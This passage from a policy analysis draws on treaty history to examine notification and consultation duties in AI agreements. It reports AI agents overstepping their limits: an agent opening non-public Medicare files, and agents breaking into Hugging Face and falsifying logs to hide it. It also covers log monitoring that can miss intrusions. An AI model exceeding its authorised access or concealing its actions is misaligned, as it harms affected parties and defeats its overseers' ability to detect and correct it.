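The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the post-war period, lost power in September 2009. The new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an investigation. According to the foreign ministry (2010), officials searched 4,423 files and released 331 documents. They found copies of the record of discussion, but also many documents that were evidence against a shared understanding on port calls. They concluded that the two governments had probably understood the matter differently.

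The foreign ministry's *いわゆる「密約」問題に関する有識者委員会報告書* (2010), a report by a panel of six scholars on the "secret pacts", distinguishes two kinds of secret pact. The narrow kind needs a written text, while the broad kind is an unwritten understanding that differs in important ways from what the public has been told. The report places port calls in the broad category, because each government knew that the other read the consultation clause differently and both helped to conceal the difference. This "tacit agreement" began to form in 1960 and became firm during the decade.

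The panel did not accept that paragraph 2c alone proved a pact. Washington had asked for the paragraph during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, to protect the ordinary movements of ships and aircraft. The wording was also too broad for a rule about port calls. "Entry" does not imply later departure, and the same sentence covers small deployments on land. On the American reading, a small army unit with nuclear weapons could therefore have entered Japan without consultation.

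Ota disagrees, arguing that the record itself was the secret deal and that Kishi and Fujiyama knowingly accepted the American meaning in 1960, partly because the US Navy had pressed so hard for it. Ryohei Murata, a former vice foreign minister, had also dated the pact to 1960, in interviews that The Japan Times' *Come clean on secret agreement* (2009) discussed. Ryall's *Did Tokyo secretly allow US warships carrying nuclear weapons to dock* reports that the historian Takashi Shinobu, who spent 20 years researching the negotiations, found documents in American archives showing that Japan secretly allowed visits by US warships carrying nuclear weapons.

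Other evidence favours the panel. Shinobu, in *核持ち込みの事前協議をめぐる日米交渉*, quotes a Japanese memo according to which nobody had any record or memory of specifically discussing port calls, while the American negotiators had thought the meaning self-evident. In 1977 an American diplomat, Thomas Shoesmith, told the foreign ministry he had found no sign that the Americans had tried to explain that meaning in 1960. The dispute matters more for judging Kishi's honesty than for judging the clause, since after April 1963 the Japanese government knew the American reading and let the ships come.

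The disagreement over the meaning of "bringing in" has continued. The United States stopped arming its surface ships with nuclear weapons after the Cold War, but the Japanese government still counted port calls as "bringing in" in 2022, according to the National Security Strategy Working Team's *非核三原則について* (2022).

### What each side got, and what Eisenhower promised

Both governments had good reasons to avoid the question. Kishi and his successors needed to assure an anti-nuclear public that Japan had a say, but they also wanted American protection. In January 1965 Sato told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that he expected immediate nuclear retaliation if war came, and suggested that the weapons could be launched from the sea. Japan even kept its territorial waters at three miles in five straits, instead of the twelve it could have claimed, to avoid disputes over nuclear-armed ships, as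 Tanaka recounts in the introduction to *Nuclear Noh Drama* (Tanaka and Wampler, 2009).

The United States wanted to move its fleet freely. A request for consultation would also have revealed that a ship carried nuclear weapons, which US policy was to neither confirm nor deny. The panel reasoned that if every visit by a nuclear-armed ship had required a request, the Seventh Fleet could not have used Japanese ports and the alliance would have been unworkable.

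President Dwight Eisenhower nevertheless assured Kishi, in their joint communiqué of 19 January 1960, that the United States had "no intention of acting in a manner contrary to the wishes" of the Japanese government in matters involving prior consultation. This political commitment came close to a veto, but it covered only those matters, so it had the same gap as the notes.

It probably also made Washington less willing to consult. By 1972 the State Department understood that Tokyo would refuse any request to bring in a nuclear-armed ship. A refusal would have forced the United States to keep the ship away or break a president's word, and it could avoid that choice by not asking.

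The clause may still have had some effect on land. In a July 1961 memo, the State Department told the White House that requests to deploy nuclear weapons in Japan had to go to the Japanese government, whereas American forces in West Germany, South Korea and the Philippines faced no such restriction. There is no record of complete nuclear weapons stored on Japan's main islands after 1960. However, the US military had no duty to consult in the 1950s and had already settled for storing only non-nuclear components there, because Ambassador John Allison feared the public reaction. Japanese opinion may therefore have been enough to keep complete weapons off the main islands, even without the clause.

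### "Deployment" in an AI agreement

A clause on frontier AI that obliges A to consult before "deployment" or "release" could be interpreted narrowly in the same way. B and C might assume that the word covers any use of the model, while A could argue that a model D's engineers are only using internally has not been released.

Limited previews are the closest parallel to the Midway. D gives 50 selected companies access for testing, and A does not regard this as a release. Six months later, 5,000 companies have access and the test has no end date, though no single step looked like the event described in the clause.

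If the clause covers models deployed "in A", it would not apply when D runs its model in a data centre in E and sells access from there, including to customers in B. A clause that covers only models hosted in B would not apply either.

Drafters can avoid much of this by describing the act itself as the first time anyone outside a named team can use the model, for any purpose and on any computer anywhere. If they want to exempt internal research or a small preview, they can cap the number of users and set a date when the exemption expires. They should be especially wary of a sentence that leaves "existing practices" untouched, because a developer's practices may already include most of what worries the other parties. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need matching definitions in both languages, in the public text, before anyone signs.

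The parties could also require A to state every three months, yes or no, whether any model has passed that point. A false answer would itself be a breach, and B and C would no longer have to guess what A's silence means.

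## Notification duties

The US Navy knew which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, but the US government chose not to tell Japan. A notice about an AI incident can fail even when everyone is honest, because it has to go through more people. In the A-B-C example, someone at D must notice that a model has done something odd, recognise that the rules cover it, and report it to A. Officials in A must then decide that it is serious enough to tell B, and someone in B must receive and understand the message. If each of these five steps works nine times out of ten (an invented figure), B learns of only 59% of such events.

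Delays also add up across steps, and a deadline usually covers only one step. If A has 72 hours to give notice after learning of an incident, but D took ten weeks to discover it, A can meet its deadline and B will still hear far too late. Governments have had notification duties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for decades, and in both fields notices have failed to arrive.

### Nuclear accidents

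A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Swedish officials began asking Moscow what had happened, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

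The year before the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about nuclear accidents. Five months after Chernobyl, on 26 September 1986, governments adopted a treaty, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

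The duty arises when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, when and where. It must follow up with details such as the composition of the release, the weather and any protective measures.

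An AI agreement could copy two features of this text. The words "likely" and "may" mean that a state can't wait for confirmed harm before reporting. The duty also covers accidents at facilities run by private companies under the state's jurisdiction. The convention invites states to report accidents with nuclear weapons but doesn't require them to.

The convention sets no radiation level that triggers notification and no deadline in hours. Another party could argue that an accident met the threshold whatever the responsible government thought, so on paper the trigger is not self-judged. In practice, the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement and often the only one, because the convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect. Some parties have also opted out of binding dispute settlement. The IAEA's list of reservations records China's declaration that it would not be bound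 by either of the convention's two procedures, arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. The IAEA learned of it from the countries that had detected it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. German experts used wind data to trace the release back to a probable source in the southern Urals. The IAEA asked its members for data, but none declared an accident or said it knew of a source.

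Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, immediately denied responsibility for the ruthenium release. Russian officials later suggested that the source was a satellite's battery that had burned up on re-entry. In January 2018 a Russian institute invited foreign experts to investigate, but their commission reached no joint conclusion. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted this. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reported that a later study found Mayak to be the most likely source, and that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, still denied any incident.

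Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify, because concentrations in the rest of Europe were too low to endanger anyone and the release therefore had no safety significance for other states. The French radiation-protection institute estimated that a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres, so an accident can be serious locally and still arguably fall below the international threshold. The argument has a weakness, though. The duty depends on what might happen, as judged at the time of the accident, and nobody at the plant could have known then where the wind would carry the material.

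In both 1986 and 2017, other countries found out because radioactive particles drifted into their air filters. B and C have no comparable way to detect a model misbehaving inside D's data centre. They would notice only if the model reached one of their own computer systems, and they might miss it even then.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, divide the work into steps. Some diseases, like the smallpox mentioned earlier, always require a notice. For other events, officials use a decision instrument, a flow chart built around four questions:

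1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing its assessment. Under the regulations, national authorities should also be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the state should notify WHO within three days of receiving a report.

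WHO doesn't have to wait for the notice. It may take reports from doctors, journalists or other governments, but must ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it declines WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger justifies it. These other sources are important because announcing an outbreak often harms the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries began banning flights from southern Africa within days.

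WHO learned of Covid-19 by the second route. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a public bulletin from Wuhan's health authorities about a cluster of pneumonia cases, along with a report on ProMED, an online disease-alert service. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed these weeks in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). It found that clinicians in Wuhan quickly spotted the unusual cases, but that the international procedures for notifying, verifying and declaring an emergency were too slow for a respiratory virus. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, but the panel thought it could have done so on 22 January, when its emergency committee first met. Even after the declaration, many governments spent February waiting to see what would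 happen.

The panel recommended that WHO be free to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without the government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. States did not go that far when they amended the regulations in June 2024. The amendments, in force since September 2025, add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and create a committee to help states comply. But WHO still needs a government's consent to investigate on its territory, and the 24-hour notification deadline still runs from the end of the government's assessment, so a government can delay the deadline by prolonging its assessment. The United States rejected the amendments.

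### Calls that nobody answered

Notification also requires someone on the other side to receive the message. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American calls on the hotline to Beijing went unanswered, as they had in 1999 after US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

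The two defence ministries later opened a telephone line of their own. On 4 February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and said a few days later that the American attack had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The line would have been slow anyway, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

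In an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), an expert on Chinese policy said that Beijing typically prefers direct bilateral communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation. So if Chinese leaders don't answer a call, US officials can't tell from the silence alone whether the leaders don't see the danger, want to show anger, or haven't yet agreed on what to say.

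A notification duty is easier to meet than these cases suggest, because in 2001 and 2023 Washington wanted a conversation. A party that only has to notify the others can meet its duty by sending a written message, whether or not anyone responds. In 1988, Washington and Moscow opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock, to exchange written notices about missile launches and other military activities. The nuclear accident convention also requires contact points that are available at all times.

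The people at those contact points would need technical knowledge of AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing channels lack the expertise to judge how significant an AI incident is, and that the two governments have no shared definitions to fall back on. A duty officer who is told that "an agent has left its sandbox" (the closed environment in which a developer tests it) needs to know whether the incident calls for emergency action, such as shutting down a power grid, or no immediate action.

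### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced an agreement, and Beijing published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

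| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses the ordinary term for AI. The difference may never matter, but a future American official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could argue that the model in question was nowhere near superintelligent. That argument would not work under the Chinese text, so the two sides could end up with different triggers for notification, as the United States and Japan did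 over the word "introduction".

A bigger gap is that the two governments have agreed to build a channel for sending notices, but neither text obliges anyone to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Chinese summary of the September agreement mentions neither testing nor the speed of an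 alert.

*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

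Bessent described alerts about incidents involving a government's own models. Such alerts would not cover a case imagined in a Lawfare article on AI hotlines, in which China learns that an AI system from a company in a third country is behaving strangely and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The health regulations cover the equivalent case by also requiring a state to tell WHO within 24 hours about evidence of a health risk outside its territory that could spread through travel or trade.

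Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these accounts mentions a threshold, deadline or contact point for the incident channel, or a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami in December.

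Before an earlier round of talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled on the maritime safety talks that the two militaries began in 1998. Regular meetings would give technical staff a chance to agree on definitions and get to know each other before a crisis. The maritime talks are only a moderately encouraging precedent. They did not prevent the failed calls of 2001, and China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Similar disputes could disrupt AI talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

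Using the channel routinely might make it more reliable. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* argues that regular incident reports would let both countries spot patterns and prevent further failures. Each government would also get used to receiving bad news from the other without treating every message as an accusation. But frequent reports would reveal more about the weaknesses of each country's models, and a government that fears an attack has good reason to keep those secret.

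### What governments can pass on

The American government does not train frontier models, so it must learn of an incident from others before it can warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Gomez and Machado similarly argue that thresholds in general work only if the people who must apply them have the necessary data at the time.

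Outsiders can supply some of the missing information, but the developer usually has the best evidence, such as the model's logs. When an incident happens during training, the developer often has the only evidence.

Under China's general cybersecurity rules, most network operators have had four hours to report larger incidents since November 2025. In the United States, the main rules written for frontier AI come from individual states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The final version of the New York law closely follows California's definitions. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, sets numerical deadlines for this reporting.

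| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: mostly actual harm, plus a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
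| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident | New York State |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |

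Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This is sensible, because a company can't report what it doesn't know, but it also gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring.

The reports may also never reach anyone who could warn another country. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward a report to the federal government, but the law does not require it to and sets no deadline. Suppose a Californian developer discovers on 1 March that a model has caused serious harm, with no further danger to life. The developer can wait until 16 March to report it. If the state office then takes a week to forward the report and the federal government takes three days to assess it, the Chinese government is told on 26 March at the earliest, without anyone having missed a deadline. A 24-hour deadline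 between the two governments would shorten the total by two days.

Given that calculation, negotiators should probably concentrate on domestic reporting rules. A treaty could oblige A to make its developers report directly to a national office within, say, 48 hours, and to forward the reports that meet the threshold within another 24. A would then be responsible for any gaps in its own reporting rules. A federal country may need to pass a new national law before it can sign.

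### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed records tied to individual patients. The company learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

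If OpenAI learned of the incident on 1 August, it took 44 days to find out and another 40 to tell the Australian government. If it learned on 31 August, it took 74 days to find out and another 10 to tell the government. Either way, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident.

California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare incident. The agent opened files that it should not have seen, but it hurt nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. In an earlier incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA. That conduct might qualify as deception under SB 53 if the agents were hiding it from OpenAI itself and if it also showed a materially higher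 risk of catastrophe.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its final definitions would probably have led to the same result. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader and covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A regulator could have argued that an agent entering a foreign government's files without being asked met that test, though OpenAI could have replied that access to health statistics has little bearing on the risk of mass casualties.

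The EU code is the most likely to apply, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could dispute whether the breach was serious and whether the code covers an exercise that affected only Australia. If the code did apply, the notification deadline would have fallen between 6 August and 5 September. OpenAI did not message the Australian government until after 5 September.

| Rule | Would it have covered the event? | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
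|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Possibly | 6 August | 5 September |

Even a report that met all of these deadlines would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU. None of the rules requires a developer to notify a government when its model has opened that government's files. The channel between the US and China would not have helped either, since Australia has no part in it. Triolo thinks that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger for that channel, so the same event might have qualified if the portal had been Chinese.

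Under the four questions from the health regulations, adapted to AI, this event would probably have required a notice. The answer to the first question is no, because the impact was modest without patient records. But the event was certainly unexpected, and it could have spread, since the same model might have opened another country's files in another exercise. Those two yes answers are enough to require a notice, without proof that anyone suffered harm.

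If a rule had covered the event and required OpenAI to inform Canberra within 72 hours, the message would have arrived only 7 to 37 days sooner. Australia would still have waited at least 47 days, and perhaps 77. To shorten that remaining wait, OpenAI would have had to look for the problem. The EU code and SB 53 both call for developers to have ways of identifying incidents, but neither sets a deadline for checking the logs.

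An AI agreement could set a schedule for reviewing logs. If party A had to make developer D review the logs of every agent with internet access once a week, and D then had 72 hours to report any intrusion, party B would learn of it within about ten days, assuming that the review found it and A forwarded the report at once. D's engineers could not read all those logs themselves, so they would have to use software, perhaps another AI model, which can also miss intrusions. The first report could state only which system the agent entered, when, and whether D has stopped the agent. B could then check its own logs for anything that D had missed.

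## Consultation duties

A consultation duty obliges one party to listen to the other before it acts, though it still makes the decision itself. A notice only lets the other party prepare. International courts have worked out what consultation requires, mostly in disputes about rivers. Governments have accepted such duties towards both allies and adversaries, and several crises have shown what happens when one party has already made up its mind.

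### What good faith requires

France wanted to use Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity. The lake normally drained into a river that flowed into Spain, where farmers used the water for irrigation. France planned to divert the water down a different valley and return an equal amount to the river through a tunnel, upstream of the farmers. Under rules agreed in 1866, France had to notify Spain of such works. Spain argued that France also needed Spain's consent.

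The arbitral tribunal in the Lac Lanoux award (1957) ruled for France. It found no general rule that a state must obtain its neighbour's agreement before using a shared river, because such a rule would give the neighbour a veto over what the state does on its own territory. But France did have to examine Spain's interests seriously and give them a reasonable place in its plans. The tribunal said a state could breach this duty by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

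France had done none of these things, and it had changed its position as a result of the talks. It was at first willing to return only as much water as the Spanish users actually needed, but later agreed to return the full amount.

The tribunal also held that a state exposed to the effects of its neighbour's works is the sole judge of its own interests and may insist on being told about the plans. If the same principle applied to AI, A could not avoid consulting B by deciding that D's model posed no danger in B.

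In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the International Court of Justice dealt with a duty to negotiate, which is stronger than a duty to consult because the parties must aim for an agreement. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had to settle how to divide the seabed. The Court said their negotiations had to be meaningful, which they would not be if one side insisted on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". By this standard, A would struggle to consult in good faith after D had announced a launch date and started selling subscriptions. B would still have to prove that A was unwilling to change its plans, which would be difficult because A's diplomats could appear open to changes they had already ruled out.

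The Court applied similar reasoning to an international organisation in its advisory opinion on the WHO and Egypt (1980). After Egypt made peace with Israel, several Arab governments wanted the WHO to move its regional office out of Alexandria. The two sides disagreed about whether a clause in the 1951 agreement between Egypt and the WHO, which provided for two years' notice, covered such a move. The Court advised that, whatever the answer, Egypt and the WHO had to consult in good faith on whether and how to move the office, and that the WHO would have to give Egypt reasonable notice. Egypt could not make the office stay, but it had to be consulted because of its long relationship with the WHO as host and the disruption that a sudden departure would cause.

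In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court found that Uruguay had breached a 1975 treaty with Argentina by authorising two pulp mills on the river they share. The treaty required Uruguay to go through a joint river commission first and, if Argentina objected, to negotiate within a period of 180 days. Uruguay issued permits without waiting. The Court reasoned that consultation would be pointless if Uruguay could authorise or build the mills during the talks. The duty to consult therefore included an implied standstill until the negotiating period ended. After that, Uruguay could build even though Argentina still objected.

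Argentina asked the Court to have the one completed mill dismantled. The Court refused because it had found no breach of the treaty's pollution rules, and it considered declaring that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules a sufficient remedy. By then the mill had been running for more than two years. In 2006 the Court had also declined to stop construction while the case was pending.

B and C could sue if A let D release its model on the second day of a 30-day consultation, provided that A had accepted a court's jurisdiction. But Argentina waited almost four years for its judgment, which is too long to affect the release of an AI model. A court also might not read the standstill implied in the 1975 treaty into a clause that says only that the parties "will consult", since the treaty set out a detailed procedure with fixed periods.

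### Allies who had already decided

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty (1949) requires NATO's members to consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", a member's territory, independence or security is under threat. A single member can therefore trigger the duty, whereas under the notes with Japan the United States in practice decided whether it had to consult.

By NATO's count, members had invoked the article nine times by the end of September 2025, all since 2003. Turkey made five of the requests, mostly over the wars in Iraq and Syria. The other four followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the entry of drones into Polish airspace and fighter jets into Estonian airspace in September 2025. Two days after Poland's request over the drones, NATO announced that it would strengthen its defences along its eastern border.

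All nine requests for consultation under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty concerned dangers from outside the alliance that most members wanted to address. The duty to consult is much harder to enforce when an ally plans to do something the others would oppose. Article 4 doesn't expressly require a member to consult before it acts, and Britain and France went to war with Egypt in 1956 without doing so.

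Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. On 24 October, at Sèvres near Paris, British and French officials secretly agreed with Israel on a plan to attack Egypt. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French aircraft began bombing two days later. Britain and France had a week between the agreement and the bombing to consult the United States and the rest of NATO, but chose not to because they expected Washington to object.

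The United States then refused to support the pound while Britain's currency reserves were draining away, and Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. Failing to consult had badly hurt Britain, but it stopped because it depended on American money, not because of Article 4.

NATO asked the foreign ministers of Canada, Italy and Norway, soon known as the Three Wise Men, to study political cooperation. Their report, which NATO's council approved in December 1956, said that consultation means discussing problems while policy is still forming, "before national positions become fixed", and not just informing allies of a decision or seeking their support for it. The report also said that a government should not adopt firm policies on matters that significantly affect the alliance or any member without adequate advance consultation, unless circumstances make this "obviously and demonstrably impossible".

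### The urgency exception

Nuclear weapons made that last condition hard to meet. A Soviet missile could reach Western Europe within minutes, but the allies wanted a say before anyone used nuclear weapons on their behalf. Britain had wanted a say since at least 1950, when President Harry Truman made his promise to Prime Minister Clement Attlee.

In May 1962, NATO ministers meeting in Athens adopted guidelines under which the nuclear powers would consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting". The guidelines distinguished three cases. After an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack, there would be extremely limited opportunity to consult. In a full-scale conventional attack, the allies expected to have time to consult. In a smaller attack that NATO's conventional forces couldn't hold, the nuclear powers would consult their allies before any decision to use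 nuclear weapons.

The Athens wording is much looser than that of the Three Wise Men. Under the 1956 report, a government that hasn't consulted should be able to show that it could not have done so. The Athens phrase doesn't require this. It also covers "circumstances" as well as time, so a government with several hours to spare could still decide that the circumstances did not permit a discussion. The guidelines do not specify who judges whether time and circumstances permit, so in practice the government that controls the weapons decides.

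The United States took a decision of this kind in October 1973, during the war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria. On the evening of 24 October, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed to President Richard Nixon that the two powers send troops to enforce a ceasefire, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. About two hours later, Henry Kissinger and other senior officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide while Nixon slept. Kissinger told the British ambassador during the night. The rest of NATO learned of the alert only hours after it had begun, although it covered American forces stationed in allied countries.

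Two hours is very little time for consulting more than a dozen governments, and the delay might have encouraged Moscow to move. But Kissinger's memoirs give a second reason for not consulting them, which is that Washington could not have accepted a judgement different from its own. More time would therefore have made little difference.

An urgency exception thus covers A both when it wants to consult but can't and when it could consult but doesn't want to hear the answer, and outsiders can't tell these situations apart. Suez was an extreme case of the second, since Britain and France had a week to consult but kept their plan secret.

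In an AI agreement, the exception should matter less for releases than for emergency shutdowns. A developer chooses its own launch date, usually weeks ahead, so D's release is almost never urgent. D may feel pressed to release quickly when a competitor launches, but that is a commercial reason, and a drafter can exclude it in one sentence. When criminals are already misusing a model, each hour spent consulting before it is shut off can allow more harm.

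### Washington and Moscow

The alert also tested an agreement between the adversaries. On 22 June 1973, four months earlier, Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. If relations between the two powers, between either of them and other countries, or between other countries appeared to involve a risk of nuclear war, Article IV required the two powers to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert that risk.

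This clause replaced a much stronger Soviet proposal, first made in 1972, that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger regarded the proposal as a trap, because Western Europe relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. Over more than a year, he turned it into what he called a "somewhat banal" statement in favour of peace. A British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, helped him write the American counterproposal.

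Brimelow's role is probably the best example here of the early consultation that the Three Wise Men wanted. Britain could influence the text because Washington hadn't settled on one yet. The agreement gave the other allies much less, since Article V leaves each power "free to inform" its allies about the consultations but doesn't require it to.

When war broke out on 6 October, the Soviet leaders had known for days that it was coming and had started flying the families of Soviet personnel out of Egypt and Syria, but they had not warned Washington. They could argue that Article IV did not yet apply, since an attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel did not by itself involve a risk of nuclear war. The two governments talked a great deal after that. Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October, where they agreed on the text of a ceasefire resolution.

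By the night of 24 October, the condition in Article IV had almost certainly been met. One could read Brezhnev's message as a request for consultation, though it included a threat. Washington raised its alert level before replying some hours later in a letter signed in Nixon's name. Citing Article II, on the use of force, Washington warned that Soviet intervention would violate the agreement. The next day Moscow accepted a United Nations force without Soviet or American troops.

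Article IV probably deserves little credit for this, because the two governments had direct lines of communication and strong reasons to use them even without the agreement. The agreement did let Washington accuse Moscow of violating it, which may have added a little weight to the letter. Kissinger later called the agreement only "marginally useful" and doubted that it had been worth the effort.

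### Ukraine's requests

Article IV applied to two powers that both feared nuclear war, but the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 depended on Russia, which later wanted what the memorandum was meant to prevent. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to give them up. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Under paragraph 6, the four states agreed to consult if a situation raised a question about these commitments.

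Russian troops took control of Crimea at the end of February 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations, and on 5 March its foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was also in Paris but did not join them. The day before, President Vladimir Putin had suggested that if Ukraine had gone through a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed no binding documents. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March.

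In February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories, and was now trying a fourth time. He said that if the talks did not take place or produced no concrete decisions, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 settlement. Russia invaded five days later, and the four signatories never met.

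The consultation paragraph is a single sentence that sets no deadline, no meeting place and no consequence for failing to attend. Britain and the United States therefore kept their promise to consult in 2014 just by attending. The drafters could have added all three terms. For example, the other parties could have agreed to treat a refusal to attend within 48 hours as a breach and to impose sanctions automatically. This probably would not have stopped Russia, which invaded despite explicit threats of sanctions, but Ukraine would have had a promise of specific action from Britain and the United States.

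### The order of 12 June 2026

The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reverses the situation in the A-B-C clause, because Washington was stopping access to two models and its allies wanted to keep it. A duty to consult before "deployment" would not have covered this decision, even though the United States was again deciding alone about something that other countries relied on.

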